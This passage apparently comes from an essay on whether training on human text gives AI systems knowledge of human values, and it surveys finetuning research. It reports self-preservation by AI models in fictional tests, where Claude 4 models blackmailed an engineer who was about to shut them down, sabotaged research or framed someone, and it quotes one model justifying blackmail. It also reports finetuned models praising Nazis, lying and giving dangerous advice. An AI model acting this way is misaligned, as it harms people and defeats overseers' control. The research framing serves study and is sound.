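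In both cases the stand-in was accurate, so more questions about who had been hired, or what a patient's treatment cost, would have produced more correct labels for the wrong concept. The programs needed answers about applicants' merit and patients' need. Chang makes a related complaint about systems that start out uncertain of a person's goals and learn them by asking. At some point such a system will treat its learning as complete, and what it has learned may still differ from what the person wanted. For example, a request to go to the shop comes with countless unstated restrictions, such as not going there every day.

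Chang's remedy is to give systems data about values themselves. That would correct the mismatch in the recruitment program, but the system would still have to extend the concept to new cases. A manager who labels a thousand applicants "good" or "bad" has supplied information about merit, but many rules will fit her labels, and those rules can disagree about an applicant whose career is unlike any she has seen. Chang accepts that the relevant considerations differ between kinds of choice, and she proposes a separate algorithm for each kind.

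She would involve people in the hard choices, where she thinks their responses help shape how human values develop. If she is right, some questions to the vault's owner help form the owner's values instead of collecting missing information. The owner may never have considered whether she would still have her grandmother's diamond after a jeweller had replaced it atom by atom. When the system asks, she thinks about it and decides that she would. A better survey of her earlier opinions couldn't have revealed that answer, because she didn't have one yet.

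## Does training on human text already supply it?

Miles's argument is about a learner whose only human input is labels on factual questions, but few systems now start that way. Developers first pretrain a large language model on a huge amount of text, most of it written by people, and then finetune it on examples of the work they want done. By the time such a model is trained on labelled clips of the vault, it has already processed insurance claims, heist novels, arguments over inherited rings and customer complaints about chipped stones.

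A language model's good answer about the diamond dust therefore doesn't refute the necessity reading. To refute it, the answer would have to come from a model that had learned nothing about what people want. It is hard to see how anyone could filter that information out of human text, since even a dictionary defines a weed as a plant growing where nobody wants it.

Flint and colleagues asked where the information about human values could come from. A language model can get it from the human text it is trained on. It is less clear whether the model uses this information when it extends a concept, and whether it does so as its developers would wish. In fairly familiar cases it often seems to, since models' verdicts on rules about dogs and vehicles come close to people's. In a harder test, experimenters finetune a model on examples that fit several rules, then try cases where those rules conflict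 to find out which one it learned.

### Insecure code

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues finetuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python programs, paired with answers containing security flaws that the users hadn't asked for and weren't warned about. Many rules fit these examples, from "put security flaws in Python programs" to "harm whoever asks for help". After the finetuning, the model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear when the code was secure.

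Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and used GPT-4o to write correct and incorrect answers. Finetuning on incorrect answers in any field made the model broadly misaligned, while finetuning on correct answers did not. When a user asked a model trained only on bad advice about cars for ten quick ways to make money, its list began with robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

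Nothing in the car advice distinguishes "be wrong about cars" from "be a bad character", so the model's preference for the second rule must have come from elsewhere. Two of the results suggest that the model already had that rule in some form. In one experiment, a reasoning model wrote its own answers and received only a score for each, with wrong answers scoring higher. It still became broadly misaligned, although a score contains far less information than a written answer.

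The other result comes from Wang and colleagues, who used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into many separate features, to find features that became more active after the bad finetuning. They called one of the most important the "toxic persona". Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the finetuned models suppressed them. They had trained the autoencoder on pretraining text because they expected the features that matter for generalisation to form during pretraining. The effect did not require safety training, since a version of GPT-4o without it became just as misaligned after the same finetuning.

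On this account, the model extends the examples by using what human text shows about people, such as that somebody who knowingly gives dangerous advice about brakes probably can't be trusted on medicine either. This is information about values and character, and the model uses it to produce behaviour its developers would hate.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject explanations based on personas. They took 822 prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way, and measured how far each was from the finetuning data in the original model's internal representations. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the finetuned model's answer tended to be. The rank correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before finetuning. Distance made no such difference when they instead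 told a model to play an evil character. Rewriting the same content as code instead of advice also changed how far the misalignment spread, and changes of format reduced it by 52.5% on average.

The correlation overstates how well distance predicts any single answer, because Li and colleagues averaged the answers in groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer that gave the best result. But the correlation is still good evidence against a complete change of character. Pretraining still matters on their account, since it largely determines which prompts the model represents as close together. The two accounts differ on whether the model relies on knowledge of what bad people are like or only on which texts resemble one another.

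### Old birds and dry economics

This can also happen with harmless examples. In later work on "weird generalisation", Betley and colleagues finetuned a model on outdated names for birds, and it began to answer as if it were the 19th century. A much narrower rule, "use the old names for birds", fits those examples perfectly. But most writers who used the old names lived long ago and had old-fashioned views on other subjects too.

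In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) did something similar with politics. They wrote 200 questions about economics and answered them in dry academic prose, once with a right-wing slant and once with a left-wing slant. GPT-4.1 finetuned on the right-wing answers moved to the right on topics such as criminal justice and the environment, and the left-wing answers moved it to the left. Even its views on holidays and food shifted, but its answers to control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, barely changed.

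They also gave the original model five of the training examples in its prompt, without finetuning it, and its answers moved in the same direction, though less far. The training examples contained nothing about criminal justice. The link between economic opinions and the other opinions was therefore already in the model, and finetuning strengthened it.

After the right-wing finetuning, the model's average extremity score rose from 0.09 to 0.28 on prompts designed to draw out hard-right views, and from 0.11 to 0.31 on prompts designed to draw out hard-left views. So part of the change was a greater willingness to go along with leading questions, whatever their politics. The shifts on ordinary topics are better evidence that the model learned a political rule, and they also appeared when it only had to choose between two fixed answers.

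People who hold one of these opinions often hold the others, so the model has learned something true about people, but not what a company wants it to learn when finetuning it to answer questions about tax. A new employee who read the same 200 answers would probably notice their slant, but she would not take them as instructions about criminal justice, because she would assume the company wanted her to answer questions about economics. The model had access to a great deal of text about why companies train staff, but it still extended the slant beyond economics.

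Developers can't easily foresee which rule a model will learn. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) searched automatically for finetuning data that seem ordinary but change a model's behaviour in some unrelated way, and found 6,575 such datasets for eight kinds of behaviour. Machine-learning researchers who examined 64 datasets picked a behaviour that the data would cause in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. A leading language model scored 86% on the same datasets. The search favoured data whose effects were hard to predict, so people would presumably do better with an ordinary dataset. But Ye and colleagues also cite a case from practice, Anthropic's report that business-skills data used to train Claude Opus 4.7 had made the model less honest.

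The meaning of the training data doesn't explain every side effect of training. Ye and colleagues also mention earlier work on subliminal learning, in which a model trained on number sequences from another model picked up that model's traits, such as a favourite animal, even though no reader could find the animal in the numbers. A model can therefore carry something over to new cases for reasons unrelated to what people have written about values.

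### Saying why the answer was wanted

For comparison, Betley and colleagues' original study also finetuned models on the same insecure code with different requests, in which the user gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as showing students what a vulnerability looks like. These models did not become broadly misaligned on the standard questions.

The code was the same in both datasets, so the difference came from the requests. Hiding a flaw in a customer's program is a betrayal, while giving a teacher the flawed program she asked for is helpful. Anyone who grew up among people knows this, but it isn't written in the code. If the model treated the two datasets differently for this reason, it used information about values from pretraining to infer which concept the examples illustrated.

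Two groups turned this into a technique in October 2025. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) add to each training example a sentence requesting the behaviour they don't want the model to keep, then remove the sentence after training. In their simplest experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on correct answers to arithmetic problems, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without the extra sentence, the model learned both habits. When every example began with "You always speak in Spanish", it later answered in English but often still used capitals. When the sentence was about capitals instead, the model later answered in Spanish with normal capitalisation.

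The same method reduced emergent misalignment. When Tan and colleagues put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before the insecure code, the model still learned to write insecure code but was much less likely to be harmful elsewhere. A placebo sentence of similar length and style that did not mention any flaw had no such effect. Finetuning on harmless answers that express odd tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos, had also produced some misalignment, and the "malicious" sentence reduced that too.

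Their explanation is that the sentence makes the unwanted behaviour less surprising, so training changes the model less. Suppose the model normally gives a Spanish answer a probability of 1%. In a simple case with two options, training's push towards Spanish is proportional to one minus that probability, or 0.99. If the sentence "You always speak in Spanish" raises the probability to 95%, the push falls to 0.05, about a twentieth of its earlier size. The capitals remain surprising, so the model still learns to use them.

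This works only if the model has already learned what the sentence means. Tan and colleagues tested this with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They first taught it to answer in Spanish after "You are Bob" and in capitals after "You are Alice". Then they finetuned it on answers in capitalised Spanish, each preceded by "You are Bob". The model learned the capitals much more readily than the Spanish, and the result was about the same as with a sentence that explicitly mentioned Spanish. "You are Bob" had no such effect on a model that hadn't first been taught to link Bob with Spanish.

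Here the training examples stayed the same while the background knowledge changed, and the model learned a different rule. In the vault example, this would be like teaching the learner a fact before it gets the two labels, with that fact determining whether it learns S (the screen shows the diamond) or R (the diamond is in the room). The evidence is from one small model, though, and "You are Alice" worked less well for capitals than "You are Bob" did for Spanish.

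Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, set up an ambiguity even closer to the one in the vault. They trained a model to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4, using data in which every review that mentioned ambience scored 3 or 4 and every other review scored lower. The model could learn to score reviews by how pleased the customer was or by whether the review mentioned ambience. They then tested it on reviews in which the pattern was reversed. A model trained with prompts that said to give higher scores to reviews mentioning ambience did much better than one trained without that instruction. Instructions that named the wrong feature, such as food or shoe size, helped much less.

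The review and Spanish arithmetic experiments don't involve human values. They are strong evidence that background knowledge can settle ambiguous labels, but that knowledge can be about anything. Only the insecure code experiment tests whether a model uses knowledge of what people find acceptable. The method also relies on the developer, who must know which unwanted rule the data support to write the sentence. For example, a developer who had never thought of a photograph over the lens could not warn the reporter about it.

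### What the context leaves behind

The stated reason changes where the model misbehaves but may not remove the misbehaviour. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues retested models finetuned on insecure code requested for teaching in *Conditional misalignment* (2026). GPT-4.1 was again close to 0% misaligned on the standard questions. When they added a note to each question saying that the user was preparing class materials and that the request was legitimate, the model gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time. GPT-4o did so only 0.3% of the time, so the problem isn't universal.

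A person would hardly extend the lesson like that. If a locksmith shows an apprentice how to pick a lock for a training video, the apprentice doesn't conclude that he should give bad marriage advice whenever someone is making a video. The classroom setting was supposed to excuse the behaviour, but the model seems to have learned it partly as a cue for behaving badly.

Models inoculated with "You are a malicious, evil assistant" had a similar fault. They gave misaligned answers after some harmless instructions, including "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", which had no such effect on the original model. Wichers and colleagues found that telling a model to "behave as if" a user's solution was correct made it less likely to flatter users later, while "respond as if" worked much less well. These models evidently respond to the meaning of a sentence, but also to features that no reader would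 think important.

Another of Dubiński and colleagues' experiments shows a model widening a concept by itself. They finetuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest for harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary test questions. But 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user said he was bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3% were misaligned when a user asked about making quick money in the maritime industry. The training data linked poison only to fish dishes, but the model extended "fish" to boats and the sea, and "poison" to bad advice in general. Both extensions follow associations that are common in human text, but nobody would consider either the right way to extend a recipe.

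### Reasons as well as verdicts

Developers have begun to include reasons in training. In 2024 OpenAI described deliberative alignment, a method that teaches a model the text of the company's safety policies and trains it to reason about them before it answers. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models, which describes the character it wants them to have and explains why.

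Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful comparison of reasons with bare examples. The researchers wanted to fix a fault in Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed people in fictional tests. In a typical test, the model handles a company's email and finds out that an engineer who is about to shut it down is having an affair. Two other tests gave the model the chance to sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful action in 22% of trials, on average across the three tests.

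They finetuned it on different kinds of data and measured the rate again. (A token is a word or a fragment of one.)

| Finetuning data | Size in tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| The assistant resists similar temptations | about 30 million | 15% |
| It resists them and explains its ethical reasons more fully | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
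| It advises users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

The assistant in the second row already did the right thing in every example, so correct verdicts alone had a small effect. Adding reasons had a much larger effect. The last row is the closest to concept extrapolation. Its conversations show a user asking for advice, and nobody gives the assistant any tools or threatens to shut it down. Although the tests were quite different from these conversations, the model did as well on them as it did after training on 28 times as much data that resembled the tests.

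The reasons themselves may not have made the difference. To get fuller explanations, Kutasov and colleagues first gave the model instructions such as being "deeply opposed to deception", then removed the instructions before training. The answers may have conveyed which values to hold as well as why. The advice data also depended on a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without that step, the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no training. The rewriting could have improved the verdicts, the reasons or both.

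Text that contained no examples of the tested behaviour helped too. A large set of documents about the constitution, together with stories about AIs that behave well, reduced one model's rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Many of the stories described ordinary difficult conversations and narrated the character's thoughts.

Anthropic ran these tests on its own models, with its own constitution and its own measures of success. Kutasov and colleagues say that other developers may get different results and that they themselves don't fully understand why the methods work. Another result supports the general pattern, though it compares different models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on scenarios like the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on those scenarios.

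### Knowing that it is blackmail

The blackmailing models had the concept of blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues give an example of the reasoning behind such a decision. In it, the model writes that using the affair as leverage "could be considered blackmail", calls this an ethical grey area, and decides that the stakes justify it. It applied the word correctly to its own plan. If a vault owner had asked this model "would that be blackmail?" just before it sent the email, the owner would have got a useful answer.

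The failure was therefore mostly in acting on the information, although a person with better judgement wouldn't have seen a grey area. A model's written reasoning may also leave out what led to its choice. Kutasov and colleagues think the cause was a gap in training. Nearly all of Claude 4's training in good behaviour took place in ordinary chat, whereas the tests gave the model tools and a job to do. They suggest that it therefore fell back on what pretraining had taught it to expect, and many stories about an AI facing shutdown end badly for the humans. Consistent with this, the model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario wasn't called Claude.

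If they are right, human text supplies more than one kind of relevant information. It records that people object to blackmail, and it also contains many characters who blackmail people. A model can learn both equally well, and nothing in pretraining specifies which should guide its own behaviour.

A correction can take little data, which also suggests that the knowledge was already there. Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misalignment that insecure code had caused. Anthropic asked one of its weaker models, Claude Sonnet 5, to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in 60 hours. The best one used just over 2,000 training examples, made from simple templates or public datasets, and brought the early version's scores close to those of Anthropic's released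 models.

Two thousand simple examples can't describe what people care about from scratch, but they could well be enough to bring out something the model had already learned from billions of sentences. However, the scores again come from the developer, and passing a test after a light correction is weak evidence about unusual cases. When Dubiński and colleagues finetuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good behaviour, it was almost never misaligned on the standard questions, but about 0.4% of its answers were still misaligned when the prompt resembled the coding tasks.

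### Cases nobody has written about

A sceptic can accept all of this and still say that it misses Miles's point. Blackmail is an old crime, and people who wrote about it agreed that it was wrong. A model that refuses to commit it in an unfamiliar office has applied an unchanged concept in a new setting, much as a probe can find the answer to a longer sum. Miles was asking how people would revise their concepts for cases nobody has met, and text records only their judgments of the cases they had.

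Training on human text may already supply this information, because people write about strange cases long before they meet any. In *Through the Looking-Glass*, Alice wonders whether looking-glass milk is good to drink, which is roughly the mirrored dog's problem. Chemistry textbooks explain the science behind it, and many pet owners have described what they want for their dogs. A model that combines these sources could warn the owner without having learned a special rule about mirrors. It could handle the diamond dust in the same way, since jewellers, engineers and grieving granddaughters have all written about what they value in a stone.

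Text also preserves people's arguments about what a concept should cover. Doctors, lawyers and relatives disagreed about what should count as death once machines could keep a body breathing, and they gave their reasons. A model that has learned those reasons has more information for judging a new case than one that has learned only the old and new definitions.

The sceptic's better reply is that the writers disagreed, and their arguments only partly determined what people finally adopted. Defining death as brain death suited surgeons who needed organs for transplants, and legislators had to pass laws that voters would accept. Someone who perfectly understood everything written by 1950 might still have found several plausible ways for the meaning of "dead" to develop. A system that has to answer before people have decided may learn from text which answers are reasonable, but not which one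 people will choose.

Experimenters could test this by training a model only on text from before some date. They would describe ventilators, transplants or fertility treatments that came later, ask the model how "dead" or "mother" should apply, and compare its answers with what people later decided. They would need to test many concepts, since a model could get one or two right by chance. Testing a current model on philosophers' puzzles is much less informative, because it may have read discussions of them. Flint's mirrored dog, for example, has been on the internet since 2022.

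A model also can't learn from text why the owner of this particular vault keeps her stone. If she has never told anyone, the model still has to ask her. Pretraining helps it identify the question as worth asking, but the finetuning experiments suggest that developers should check whether it does ask.
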